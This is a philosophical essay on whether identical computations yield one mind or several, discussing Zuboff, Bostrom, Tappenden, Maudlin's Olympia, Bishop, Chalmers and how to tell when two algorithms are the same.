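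A stamp becomes unique when the only other copy burns, even if the fire is in another town. This isn't puzzling, because being unique is a relation between one stamp and the others, whereas being in pain does not seem to be a relation between one sufferer and the others. If two machines on different planets run the same simulation of a woman in pain, and identical computations have only one experience, then a flip in one machine results in two sufferers instead of one, although nothing has happened to the other machine and no signal has reached it. The small size of the cause is now less puzzling, but its distance from the other machine can be a problem.

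A simpler explanation of why the second machine needed so little to have its own mind is that it already had one. The type theorist wants to say that the machine had everything a mind requires, because this makes the flip look harmless. But the more she insists on this, the harder it is to believe that running the machine had added no mind. She can answer that a second copy of a novel also has everything a novel requires, yet printing it does not add a novel. The dispute is therefore partly about whether minds are more like novels or copies of novels.

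### Zuboff's exchange of brain parts

In 2006, Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion on the question in the literature, and it favoured the type reading. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that a mad scientist has put your brain at one end of an operating table and a perfect duplicate at the other, and is feeding both the same stimulation. The scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain with the matching quarter of the duplicate. Surely you would not move to the other end of the table with that quarter. The same seems true of the second, third and fourth swaps.

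By now the left and right brains have exchanged all their material. If the scientist had swapped the two brains whole, we would have said that you had moved to the other side. The two procedures have the same result and differ only in their history, and Zuboff thinks it very implausible that this difference could determine where you are. He concludes that there was one subject with one experience from the beginning, and that it occurred in both brains.

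Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* are one novel with one hero. If someone cuts both copies down the spine and swaps the first halves, this affects the identity of the copies but not of the novel or its hero. Zuboff has done this in front of audiences. He first had the idea that duplicates share one experience as a schoolboy in 1961, and saw in it a chance of immortality. If a meteorite killed you while you were reading a sentence, he reasoned, a duplicate anywhere in the universe, at any time, would continue the same experience of reading it.

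Bostrom replies that the exchange does not undermine the token reading. At each moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, so there are two experiences throughout. The number is the same whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter.

This seems right as far as counting goes. Zuboff compares our usual view of the two subjects to two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table. If someone exchanged the ashtrays quarter by quarter, it would be just as unclear which was which at the end, but nobody would conclude that there had only ever been one ashtray. He would answer that a quarter of an ashtray can move while a quarter of a subject cannot, so the subject must be wholly at one end or the other, or at both. That may be a good reason to doubt that there is always a fact about which subject is which, but it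 is a weaker reason to think that there is only one subject.

Zuboff then considers what happens when the two brains come to differ, as they do after the flip. One brain registers a jab in the back while the other registers a familiar voice. He argues that there is still one subject, who feels the jab and hears the voice but can't combine them. He compares this to someone who can temporarily disconnect the two halves of his brain, and who uses one half to listen to a concert and the other to do some dreary studying. Zuboff thinks this person experiences both, because it would be arbitrary to pick only one, and either half would have been enough to keep him going if he had lost the other. In his view, links between experiences can reveal that they belong to one person but can't make them do so. For example, the fifth bite of a breakfast you ate 38 days ago was your experience even though you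 have forgotten it.

The best-known defender of the type reading accepts open individualism, the view that there is only one subject, so he does not think that changing B adds another. On this view, there is one subject whether one brain is in pain or a billion are, so the number of subjects does not measure how much pain there is. Deciding whether copying a brain in pain makes things worse therefore requires counting something other than subjects.

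Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* describes an argument from probability that Zuboff's later work relies on heavily. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one sperm cell out of about 200 million reached the egg first, and the same is true of each of your ancestors. For three conceptions, the odds are one in (2 × 10⁸)³, or 8 × 10²⁴. If every conscious being is you, your existence did not depend on such luck. Zuboff compares this with waking up in a hotel full of sleepers, where you should infer that the staff are waking everybody rather than one sleeper picked at random.

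The usual objection is that only people who exist can wonder why they do. Zuboff replies that this does not explain why the lucky person was you and not someone else. The comparison with the hotel is also doubtful because the sleepers exist before anyone wakes them, so each of them could have been left asleep, whereas people do not exist before they are conceived. The argument is not much help to someone who wants only the first premise, because if it works, it also implies that people who are nothing like each other are the same person.

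### One mind in many bodies

A type theorist may want to say that identical runs share a mind and different runs have different ones. Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, defends a view of this kind. He quotes a 1704 dialogue by Leibniz in which a speaker asks what prevents us from saying that two people in similar but immensely distant places are the same person, and calls this idea "a manifest absurdity". According to Tappenden, the idea seems absurd only if we assume that parts of one mind must be causally connected. If minds arise from the structure of brains, then many brains with the same structure can share one mind, just as they share one physical form, without needing to exchange signals.

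He imagines a woman called Hydra, whose body is a set of exactly similar bodies in parallel universes. When she says that the apparatus in front of her weighs one kilogram, she is right, because each apparatus in the set weighs one kilogram and she does not mean their combined weight. A sealed box in front of her contains a duck in some universes and a rabbit in others. As long as the box stays shut, there is one Hydra. When she opens it, her bodies receive different stimuli and she splits into a Hydra who sees a duck and a Hydra who sees a rabbit.

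In the lamp case, this suggests that the woman's mind divides when the extra light reaches her simulated brain, not when the bit flips, because the bit belongs to the room. It also suggests that neither of the two resulting women is newer than the other. Tappenden borrows a theory from the philosopher Ted Sider on which a person is a momentary stage, related to later stages that she *will be* and earlier ones that she *was*. On this theory, Hydra will be the one who sees the duck and will also be the one who sees the rabbit, but she will never be the pair of them. Both women came into existence through the change, and each of them was Hydra.

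That answers a question about personal identity, but it is still just as surprising that a slightly brighter lamp can turn one person into two. It also has the odd consequence, which Tappenden admits, that many momentary people take part in writing a single sentence.

Knight (2019), in *Refuting Strong AI*, starts from the same idea but reaches a conclusion far from computationalism. He argues that if an experience depends entirely on a physical configuration, an identical configuration elsewhere must produce the same person having the same experience. A scientist who hopes to teleport to another planet wants to know whether *he* will wake up there, and would take no comfort in the arrival of someone exactly like him. Knight insists that the original and the duplicate are one person, not merely two people who are exactly alike, because no physical difference could distinguish them.

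But they differ physically, since they consist of different matter in different places. Max Black's two spheres are alike in every quality, and there are still two. The scientist's worry is also about survival, and he could have it even if everyone agreed on how many experiences there were on each planet.

The rest of the argument concerns copies that diverge. Knight imagines two identical people so far apart that light cannot travel from one to the other in time. One bites into a red apple and finds it delicious, while the other bites into a green one and finds it too sour. Knight argues that if the two were a single person until then, that person's experience can't stop, because either copy would have carried on without the other, and he can't taste both apples, because no signal could bring the two tastes together. Knight concludes that a conscious state can continue in only one way. A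 computer can always go back to an earlier state and continue differently with new input, so he infers that no program is conscious and that nothing can copy or recreate a conscious state. He concedes that some unknown mechanism would have to prevent the copying, and that it seems to require a record of every past conscious state, instantly available throughout the universe.

A computationalist would do better to question the step from two copies to one person. If there were two people from the start, each tastes one apple and there is no conflict. Knight omits this possibility because he has already ruled it out. A computationalist could also accept Zuboff's answer that one subject tastes both apples, since that subject need not be able to compare them. The technician with the lamp makes two copies diverge and then resets one of them, both of which Knight considers impossible. If the type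 reading leads to Knight's conclusion, computationalists have a reason to reject that reading.

### Whether copies can be counted

Another defence of the type reading is that there is no good way to count runs. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes the argument to Mihnea Maftei. Someone could build a computer out of falling dominoes, then cut every domino in half. Or a person could carry out a program with pencil and paper, then make two strokes wherever she had made one. Are there now two minds? Would there be two if she just used a thicker pencil? The resulting position, which the post calls "Ignore-Copies", is that the number of physical copies of an experience can't matter because it is not well defined.

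Strictly speaking, this differs from the type reading, on which there is definitely one experience. Even if some counts are unclear, others are definite. The number of clouds in a patch of sky is often unclear, but a cloud on the eastern horizon and another on the western horizon are two clouds. The two computers in the lamp example are also clearly two, because they were separate machines from the start. For a computer being gradually divided, Bostrom draws the line where the halves become able to compute independently. If that leaves some cases unclear, so does the type reading, which needs a standard for when two computations are alike enough to be the same.

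The post is mainly about a conflict with quantum mechanics. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose Alice measures a particle, and the Born rule, which quantum mechanics uses to calculate probabilities, gives outcome 0 a probability of 2/3 and outcome 1 a probability of 1/3. There seems to be one Alice who sees 0 and one who sees 1, so a defender of the interpretation has to explain why she should not consider the two outcomes equally likely.

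Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll derive the Born rule by considering the short period between the measurement and Alice learning its result. During this period, two Alices are in the same conscious state, and each can wonder which branch she is in. Someone who thinks identical copies have only one experience has to say that this question makes no sense, because the two Alices share a single experience until they learn the result, and there is nothing to be uncertain about.

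David Deutsch's derivation relies on rational choice instead, and the post restates it for twelve identical computers. Let V(*x*, *y*) be the value, to the shared conscious state, of a game in which six computers receive a reward *x* and six receive *y*. Three assumptions seem reasonable. Adding an amount to both rewards adds it to the value, reversing the sign of both rewards reverses the sign of the value, and swapping the rewards makes no difference. Subtracting *x* + *y* from both rewards turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, −*x*), so:

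V(*x*, *y*) − (*x* + *y*) = −V(*x*, *y*), and therefore V(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*)/2

By similar reasoning, a game with three groups of four is worth the average of its three rewards. Suppose eight computers receive *x* and the remaining four receive *y*. Then half of the eight gain a further *z* and the other half lose *z*. This second step is worth nothing to any of them in advance, so it should not change the value of the game. But it leaves three groups of four with rewards of *x* + *z*, *x* − *z* and *y*, which average (2*x* + *y*)/3. If *y* is zero, rewarding eight computers is therefore worth 2*x*/3, while rewarding six is worth only *x*/2.

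Someone who ignores copies must value the two equally, so she has to reject this argument and, according to the post, should therefore reject Deutsch's original too. The example is also a problem for a type theorist who gives every distinct experience equal weight. The follow-up raises her count of experiences from two to three, which changes her valuation of the rewards from (*x* + *y*)/2 to (2*x* + *y*)/3. As in the lamp problem, an arbitrarily small change makes the value jump, since this happens however small the amount *z* is, provided the computers notice it.

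Counting distinct experiences also gives the wrong predictions for Alice, at least in a simple model. If she repeats her measurement *N* times, there are 2ᴺ distinguishable Alices, one for each sequence of results. When *N* is large, the great majority of them have seen 0 about half the time rather than two-thirds of the time. According to the post, other quantum events might alter the count in a way that restores the Born rule, but there is no particular reason to expect this. The post leaves open whether to give up many worlds, stop ignoring copies, or look for a better derivation.

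A reader's comment persuaded the post's author of a further reason to hope that the two views are not both true. Somebody could fill a few gigabytes of memory with random bits from a quantum source and run them as a program. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every program of that size would then run in some branch, including every mind that fits. Bostrom's worry that our acts could add no experience would therefore arise even if space were finite.

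Tappenden thinks that the type reading supports the many-worlds interpretation. When Hydra splits, the probability of an outcome is the share of her bodies for which it occurs, and in the quantum case the Born rule gives that share. In *Set Theory and Many Worlds*, Tappenden (2023) adds that Hydra can be uncertain beforehand even if she knows that she will split. His view differs from Ignore-Copies because copies still affect probability, although they do not add minds. A type theorist could answer the argument about background radiation in the same way, since a far larger share of bodies would get a reading of 2.7 than a reading of 3.1.

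This is probably the best defence of the type reading, but it brings the view much closer to the token reading. If we should expect an experience more because more bodies have it, it is unclear why a pain should not also be worse because more bodies have it. And if we measure experience by counting the bodies that have it, the technician's flip adds nothing, because it only turns one experience with two machines into two experiences with one machine each.

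## Whether a change to idle parts can add a mind

On the token reading, the brighter lamp does not add a mind, but a token theorist still has to explain how one run can become two. The question arises with the water computer's sheet, and Bostrom had earlier tried to answer it for a simpler object, a copper wire.

### Four steps for a copper wire

The wire is part of a computer simulating a person and her surroundings. In the first step, electrical signals pass along it as usual. In the second, we imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire and assume that no current crosses it. In the third, we insert a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was. In the fourth, we cut along the insulation and move the two halves far apart. The same steps work for logic gates and memory registers, so the result is two complete computers. The strength of the signals plays no part in the computation,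 but Bostrom still adjusts the power supply at the end so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

There is one stream of experience at the first step and, on the token reading, there are two after the fourth. The second mind does not appear at the second step, because imagining a plane does not change the wire. Nor does it appear at the fourth, which only separates two conductors that already work independently. So it must appear at the third step, when the sheet goes in, even though no current was crossing that place.

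Bostrom's explanation is that the sheet removes a counterfactual dependence. Before the third step, current would have flowed around any obstacle in the upper half of the wire, as water would in the uncut water computer, so the halves could not have carried out different computations. After the third step, a half that received different inputs would compute on them independently. But nothing blocks the wire and both halves receive the same inputs, so the signals run exactly as before. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence seems to be crucial for telling one mind from two.

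The token reading therefore also implies that a single step can create a mind, in this case inserting the sheet of insulation. This is a larger change than flipping a bit, since the insulation has to run through every component of the computer. But it has a smaller effect, because flipping the bit made a lamp brighter, while inserting the sheet leaves every signal as it was. Pulling the sheet out again would remove a mind, also without changing any signal.

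### A machine with almost nothing to do

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argued that facts about what would have happened can't affect experience. A toothache occurs at a particular time, so whether someone has one at 12:05 should depend only on the physical activity at 12:05. An object that is inactive then, and doesn't affect anything active, can't cause the toothache or take it away. Maudlin says computationalists must also claim that running the right program on the right data is enough for a toothache, and that nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation. He designed a machine to show that these two claims and the claim about physical activity can't all be true.

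He starts with a computer called Klara, which runs the toothache program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, with a row of water troughs as its memory. Each trough stores one bit by being full or empty. Since the program and the starting data are fixed, an engineer can work out in advance which trough Klara will visit at each step and what it will do there.

The engineer uses this to build the second machine, Olympia, by rearranging the troughs in the order in which Klara would visit them. If Klara would visit the same trough twice, the engineer puts a trough in each position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. An arm then travels along the row from left to right. It carries a hose that fills the troughs Klara would have filled, and it knocks open the drains of those Klara would have emptied. The arm makes all the right changes in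 the right order, but it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says that a computationalist can't regard the arm as conscious, because it isn't processing any information.

He then adds backup machinery. In each trough, a latch holds a float at the water level the trough should have when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a block of wood that jams the gears of a complete copy of Klara, set to the corresponding stage of the program. As the arm passes, it releases the latch. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. There is one copy for each stop the arm makes, and one more to continue the program when the arm reaches the end. Olympia would now respond correctly to any data, as Klara would, and this is all it takes to have the program.

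When the troughs start with the expected contents, no float moves. The copies of Klara stand still, their gears not touching, and the arm does everything. A computationalist has to say that Olympia has a toothache but would not have one without the copies, even though exactly the same events would take place.

Removing the copies would be a big change, since each might be as large as the solar system, so Maudlin describes two smaller ones. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy without touching them. The copies would now jam if released, so Olympia no longer has the program and the toothache is gone. In the second, the chains rust as Olympia runs again and again, until they would snap instead of pulling out the blocks. From then on there is no toothache, though nothing in the working parts has changed. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish,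 2018) reduces the change to a single switch that connects or disconnects the idle copies, and so turns consciousness on or off.

Maudlin asks whether there is a mind at all, but his example is easily adapted to the question of how many minds there are. Suppose two Olympias run side by side, and only the first has its copies connected. On the token reading, there is one mind until someone flips the switch to connect the second machine's copies, then two until they flip it back, even though neither machine's arm moves any differently.

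Maudlin's principle also implies that inserting a sheet into the copper wire can't add a mind if the sheet blocks no actual current. If moving the halves apart can't add one either, the undivided wire must already have supported two minds, and it is again unclear how many minds an ordinary computer contains. A token theorist can count one mind before the sheet goes in only by appealing to facts about what would have happened.

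### Removing the unused branches

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a similar conclusion in small steps. A robot has a program that supposedly gives it the experience of seeing a red square, and the square stays in front of its camera the whole time. The program branches at many points depending on what the camera detects, but because the square never moves, the robot uses only one branch at each point. Bishop deletes the unused branches one by one until only a single fixed sequence of states remains. Every robot in the series goes through the same states and reports the same red square.

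If the first robot sees red and the last sees nothing, one of the deletions must have changed the experience. Yet each deletion only removes states that the robot was never going to enter. Bishop finds it implausible that removing such states could change the experience, so he concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first.

This would bring back the problem of Putnam's rock. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer goes through it if we label the first and fourth readings "1", the second and fifth "2", and the third and sixth "3". Bishop argues that if a fixed sequence is enough for an experience of red, practically every physical object has that experience. Counting minds would also be hopeless. With different labels, the same six readings match other sequences, so on the token reading one milometer could have a great many minds without anyone sliding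 in a sheet.

### Defending what would have happened

Computationalists rely on counterfactuals to avoid this result. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes the conditions that the philosopher David Chalmers places on implementation. The system's changes of state must be reliable, and its causal structure must match all the transitions that the program allows, including those the system does not make on a given run. The programs that matter for minds also have states with many parts, each of which must affect what happens next, so very few objects meet all these conditions.

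Maudlin uses the same idea to defend computationalists against a different argument. Zuboff imagined someone cutting all the connections in a brain, fitting each neuron with a device that makes it fire at the right moments, and scattering the neurons across the universe. The pattern of firing stays the same. But as Maudlin points out, each neuron would now fire regardless of what the others did, so a computationalist can deny that the scattered neurons are still running the program. His argument about Olympia depends on the same requirement about what the parts would do in other circumstances, which is why Olympia's idle copies matter. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, observes that Maudlin assumes this requirement is enough to stop complex objects from implementing every program, which would keep minds out of rocks and milometers.

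Bishop's robot argument adapts one by Chalmers, in which a surgeon gradually replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job. If her experience of red faded during the operation, she would still sincerely believe it was vivid, and it is hard to accept that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong. Chalmers replies that Bishop's case is different because deleting the branches gradually turns the robot into a "wind-up" system, which plausibly destroys its beliefs. If its experience faded, a robot without beliefs would not be mistaken about it.

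Bishop had tried to show that a robot can lose sensitivity to the outside world without any effect on its experience. If a fault makes the camera's memory store a red square permanently, the robot will report a red square whatever is in front of it, but its program still works normally. Chalmers accepts that such a robot could be conscious. He cares whether its internal processing would respond to different data, and in this robot it still would. He compares the robot to a blind person, who is obviously conscious, and contrasts both with a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one particular series of brain states. He thinks the humanoid is most plausibly not conscious.

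This answers the example of the faulty camera well, but it helps less with Olympia. The arm follows a preprogrammed path whether or not the copies of Klara are connected, so anyone who doubts that the humanoid is conscious has much the same reason to doubt that Olympia ever is. The comparison suggests that the active parts must be sensitive to their data. It gives little support to the idea that idle backup machinery could make up for an insensitive arm.

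Chalmers also replies more generally that it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect experience, not just a mere capacity to respond differently. If the connection is mysterious anyway, the relevant properties might as well include dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions.

### Accepting that unused structure matters

Someone who takes this view can say that connecting the copies gives Olympia a toothache. Bishop objects that experience would then depend on something that isn't physical, but *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* disputes this. Bishop's objection seems too strong, and Maudlin's example of a pinball machine helps to explain why. Removing a few pins that the ball never reaches leaves its path the same but changes how it would roll after a different push. The pins are physical, and so are the strips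 of metal between the gears. A computationalist does have to give up the narrower claim that experience depends only on present activity.

That claim is attractive, though. Maudlin imagines that researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find the same firing in both. Surely they should infer that the person had the same experience twice. But if someone had cut a connection between neurons that did not fire in either period, the computationalist would have to consider whether the person was unconscious the second time. The computationalist can probably dismiss this case, because a single cut would leave almost all of the brain's capacities intact, but she can't dismiss a version in which enough unused connections are gone.

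The underlying disagreement is about whether an experience is more like an event or an ability. Maudlin grants that someone's intelligence might depend on how she would deal with other problems, but thinks this much less plausible for an itch, which is entirely present while it lasts. Olympia illustrates his objection, because the toothache would come and go with parts that play no role in anything the machine does.

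Standish considers a way to deny that the copies are idle. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the troughs have different contents in other branches, where the copies of Klara do run. The toothache would then depend on activity in those branches. A token theorist who rejected the type reading because it makes minds depend on distant galaxies should find this almost as objectionable.

### Looking only at the parts that work

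Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep computationalism without giving idle machinery a role. On his account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Extra structure is unnecessary, and a system can run a program on some inputs even if it could not run it on all of them. So hanging strips of metal between stationary gears makes no difference to what Olympia is computing.

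The account also suggests an answer to Bishop. He removes a branch by replacing a step that responds to the camera with one that leads to the same next state whatever the camera's input. This changes a part that the robot uses, as well as deleting states that it never enters. So if the experience disappears somewhere in the series, deleting the unused states need not be the cause.

Two other replies deny that Olympia is a suitable candidate for consciousness. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that, in a genuine computation, the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs doesn't cause the arm's movements, so Olympia isn't computing. Standish mentions Klein's later objection that Olympia is an oracle machine, which receives some of its results ready-made, and that consciousness might not depend on such computations. If Olympia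 has no toothache with the copies connected, disconnecting them can't remove one. Maudlin could accept much of this. He doesn't object to clockwork or water as such, and he leaves open that a hydraulic brain might be conscious if its parts acted on one another in the right pattern.

The insulating sheet can still create a mind. Bostrom says that an account like Klein's also places the doubling at the third step, when the sheet goes in. Before then, the upper and lower halves of the wire do not have separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal. Afterwards, each half of the computer has a full set of parts with their own dispositions.

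The account may not support this claim if the dispositions have to be intrinsic. The upper half of the wire is the same copper before and after the division, and that copper could always conduct. If this is enough for a separate disposition, the undivided computer already had at least two minds. If it isn't, the upper half gains its separate disposition only by losing contact with the metal below, even though no current was passing between them. In that case, the idle boundary matters again, even though the account was designed not to depend on idle structure.

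### Which small step adds the mind

Counterfactual conditions do not guarantee that even an undivided machine has only one mind. Shagrir describes a gate whose output voltage is high if both inputs are high, low if either input is low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND whether only a high voltage counts as 1 or middle and high voltages both do. When both inputs are at the middle level, the gate turns two 0s into a 0 on the first scheme and two 1s into a 1 on the second. A computer made of such gates could run the same program twice at once, with each run in a different state. One mind might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one. According to Shagrir, Chalmers accepts that a single piece of matter can have more than one mind.

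Now suppose every voltage in this computer happens to be high or low. The two schemes then assign the same value to every bit, so there are either two identical runs or one. If there are two, the second mind exists only because of how the gates would have responded to a middle voltage that never occurred. An engineer could remove the second mind by fitting ordinary gates, without changing any signal.

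The type reading gives one mind in that case, but it has the same problem in other cases. Standish compares two programs that differ in one instruction, which is AND in the first and OR in the second. If the two bits they combine are always equal, both programs go through the same states. Suppose two machines run the first program and a technician replaces this AND with an OR in one of them. If what a machine would have done with unequal bits helps determine which computation it is running, there are now two types of computation, even though the machines never differ in any state.

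The table gives the number of minds before and after each change, assuming that counterfactuals matter and that, on the type reading, there is one mind for each type of computation.

| Change | Type reading | Token reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the lamp in one of two machines | 1, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
| Slide insulation through a single machine | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Connect the idle copies in a lone Olympia | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
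| Connect them in the second of two Olympias | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Replace AND with OR where the inputs always match | 1, then 2 | 2, then 2 |

Moving from the type to the token reading therefore changes which trivial steps create minds, but some still do. The token reading has the clear advantage that a theorist can determine whether one machine has a mind of its own without examining a second. But she has to accept that a sheet can add a mind while every signal stays the same, so she cannot consistently object that flipping a bit is too small a change to add one.

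A type theorist can avoid the result in the last row of the table by ignoring differences that never show up in the states a machine actually goes through. Then it doesn't matter whether a machine contains an AND or an OR if the two would have behaved differently only on inputs the machine never received. But if only the actual sequence of states counts, it is hard to see why the milometer doesn't run the program too.

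## How small a difference makes a different computation

The argument against the type reading works only if some small change makes C a different type of computation (premise 2) and thereby produces a different experience (premise 3). Whether flipping a bit does either depends on how closely two machines must match to count as running the same computation.

The loosest standard counts two machines as matching if they give the same output for every possible input, however they arrive at it. A simulated woman would then match a table that lists her response to every possible history of inputs, and many computationalists would deny that looking up entries in a table is enough for a mind. The standard is also hard to apply in practice. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, a preprint by Noson Yanofsky, points out that no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same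 function. For machines with finite memory, it is possible in principle to check by working through all their states.

A stricter standard requires the same algorithm, and an even stricter one requires the same transitions between states. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, makes this last standard precise with combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of the values of its parts, such as the cells of a memory, and its rules determine the next state from the whole list. Miłkowski (2011) objects that this description of computation is too narrow, because physical computations also have properties such as timing, which matter a great deal in research on cognition. Someone who extended the objection to consciousness might treat two machines as different just because one runs more slowly.

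Like Marr's levels, all three standards leave out the data. If we counted minds by any of them, the flip would add none. But if the same program simulated a woman in agony and a woman who is comfortable, the two would also count as having the same experience. A type theorist therefore has to compare runs, including their data.

The strictest standard would require the machines to match in every physical detail. No two machines do, so each would have its own mind, and the type reading would give the same count as the token reading.

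A type theorist therefore wants to ignore some detail when comparing runs. But what counts as a state depends on the level at which we describe the program, so she has to say when two programs do essentially the same thing.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that this question has no precise general answer. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a definition under which programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, but programs that compute the same function can express different algorithms. Blass and his co-authors think no such definition exists.

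One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The familiar version divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder. Euclid himself used repeated subtraction. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller one. If the numbers are 18 and 48, the three versions go through these pairs:

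| Version | Successive pairs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Division | (18, 48), (12, 18), (6, 12) | 6 |
| Subtraction | (18, 48), (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12), (6, 6) | 6 |
| Nearest multiple | (18, 48), (6, 18) | 6 |

The nearest-multiple version shares only its starting point and its answer with the division version, yet mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. They would probably call the subtraction version that too. But a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide could carry out only the subtraction version, which is one reason to call it a different algorithm.

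Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs are the same algorithm often depends on what somebody wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program's output is the input to another. We can store the whole output before running the second program, which is fast but needs a lot of memory. Or we can rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character, which saves memory but takes longer. A programmer with a very small device should treat these as two algorithms, but the difference may be unimportant to someone with plenty of time and memory.

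The number of minds can't depend on anyone's purposes in this way. Percy (2024) makes a similar point in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* about whether a system is conscious at all. He argues that if the answer depended on an outside observer, one person's perspective could change whether another person is conscious.

Small differences between algorithms can also add up. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the piles in pairs. With one paper in each pile, this would be merge sort, and with all the papers in one pile, it would be insertion sort, which most people regard as a different algorithm. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the method, but doing so enough times turns merge sort into insertion sort.

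This is a bigger problem for the type theorist than for the examiner, because she uses sameness of computation to decide whether machines share one subject. Suppose three machines run slightly different programs. The first program seems the same as the second, and the second seems the same as the third, but the first and third seem different. If the first machine shares a subject with the second, and the second shares that subject with the third, then the first and third must share it too. But they can't share a subject if their computations are different. To get a consistent count, the type theorist has to treat two programs that seemed the same as different computations.

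She could choose a precise definition from computer science. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a truth value unchanged express the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues discuss behavioural equivalence, which requires two programs to have the same states, initial states and rule for getting from one state to the next. They regard it as too strict for many purposes, since even renaming a variable makes a program behaviourally different.

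Either definition would give the type theorist a definite count, but she would still have to explain why minds should follow that definition and not another. Yanofsky describes the two extreme views, that no two programs are the same and that all programs performing the same operation are the same. He considers it a subjective decision whether two programs are essentially the same. Subjectivity may be acceptable in a theory of algorithms, but it would be odd if a subjective decision determined how many people were in pain.

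### An unread bit and a working bit

A very small machine is enough to show how the standards differ. It has two bits, L and U, and receives one input bit *i* at each tick of its clock. If the input is 1, the machine reverses L; otherwise it leaves L alone. It then lights a lamp if L is 1. Nothing ever reads or changes U. With ⊕ standing for XOR, the rule is:

L(new) = L ⊕ *i*, and U(new) = U

Suppose both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. The table shows this run and two others with the same inputs, one that starts with U flipped and one that starts with L flipped. Each entry gives L followed by U.

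| Run | Start | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| U flipped | 01 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 11 |
| L flipped | 10 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 00 |

Flipping U has no effect on the lamp. Flipping L turns the lamp on whenever it would have been off, and off whenever it would have been on. Whether either flip produces a new computation depends on the standard:

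| What has to match | After flipping U | After flipping L |
|---|---|---|
| Function, with the starting bits counted as inputs | Same | Same |
| Algorithm | Same | Same |
| Transitions between states | Same | Same |
| Run, comparing only bits that affect the lamp | Same | New |
| Run, comparing all bits | New | New |
| Every physical detail | New | New |

The fourth row seems to give the type theorist the result she wants, which is that an unread bit doesn't create a mind and a change counts only if it affects something.

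But it isn't always clear which bits make a difference. Suppose an engineer connects an indicator light to U. Now U affects an output, so by the standard in the fourth row, flipping U produces a new computation, unless we say the light isn't part of the machine. Percy argues that physics alone does not determine where a computing system ends or which of its features are its outputs. He imagines a blind person typing a maths problem into a laptop, which displays it. A robot reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. The display seems to be the laptop's output, but for this user the output is the robot's speech.

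If the lamp machine simulated a person, it would be very strange for an indicator on the outside of the case to help determine whether two machines share a mind. A type theorist can reply that only effects on the simulated brain matter. This seems sensible, but it means she must know which parts of the machine belong to the mind before she can say whether two computations are the same. A bit that the program would read only in other circumstances is harder to classify, for the same reasons that Maudlin's idle machinery is.

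If we swap the labels 0 and 1 for L, the third run, where L is flipped, becomes identical to the first. The machine's rule still holds after the swap because it only specifies when to reverse L. Someone who cares only about the pattern of states, not their names, could say that even flipping L changes nothing, though the lamp is now on at exactly the opposite times. A realistic simulation of a person is unlikely to have this symmetry, because making a lamp brighter has different effects from making it dimmer. Swapping labels would therefore not generally make the two runs match.

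### Adding in the opposite order

The earlier example of two simulations that add the same pair of numbers in opposite orders falls between these cases. Suppose register A (a register is a small store for a number) holds 5 and register B holds 3. The first program computes A + B and stores the result in A, so the registers then hold 8 and 3. The second computes B + A and stores the result in B, so they hold 5 and 8.

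The two programs compute the same sum, and most people would say they use the same algorithm, but their states differ after the addition. If each program then uses the 8 and overwrites the leftover 3 or 5 without reading it, the leftover number is like the unread bit U, except that it soon disappears. If a later instruction reads that number, the order of addition might make a difference.

Now suppose that both programs put the sum in a third register and that we describe the addition as a single step. The registers hold 5, 3 and 8 in both cases, so even the states are the same. A description that included every gate in the adder could still reveal a difference, because the 5 and the 3 might enter through different inputs in the two programs. Blass and colleagues describe two programs that do the same thing in one step, though on the natural reading one looks up 7 values and the other looks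 up 63. They regard the programs as expressing the same algorithm, and say that anyone who thinks the extra work matters should describe the programs so that the states include it.

A simulation could be described in terms of neurons, registers or gates, and two orders of addition could match at one level of description but not at another. Computationalism alone doesn't determine which level to use. A type theorist may reasonably prefer the level of neurons, because what happens inside an adder has no counterpart in a brain, but justifying that choice requires a theory about which features of brains matter.

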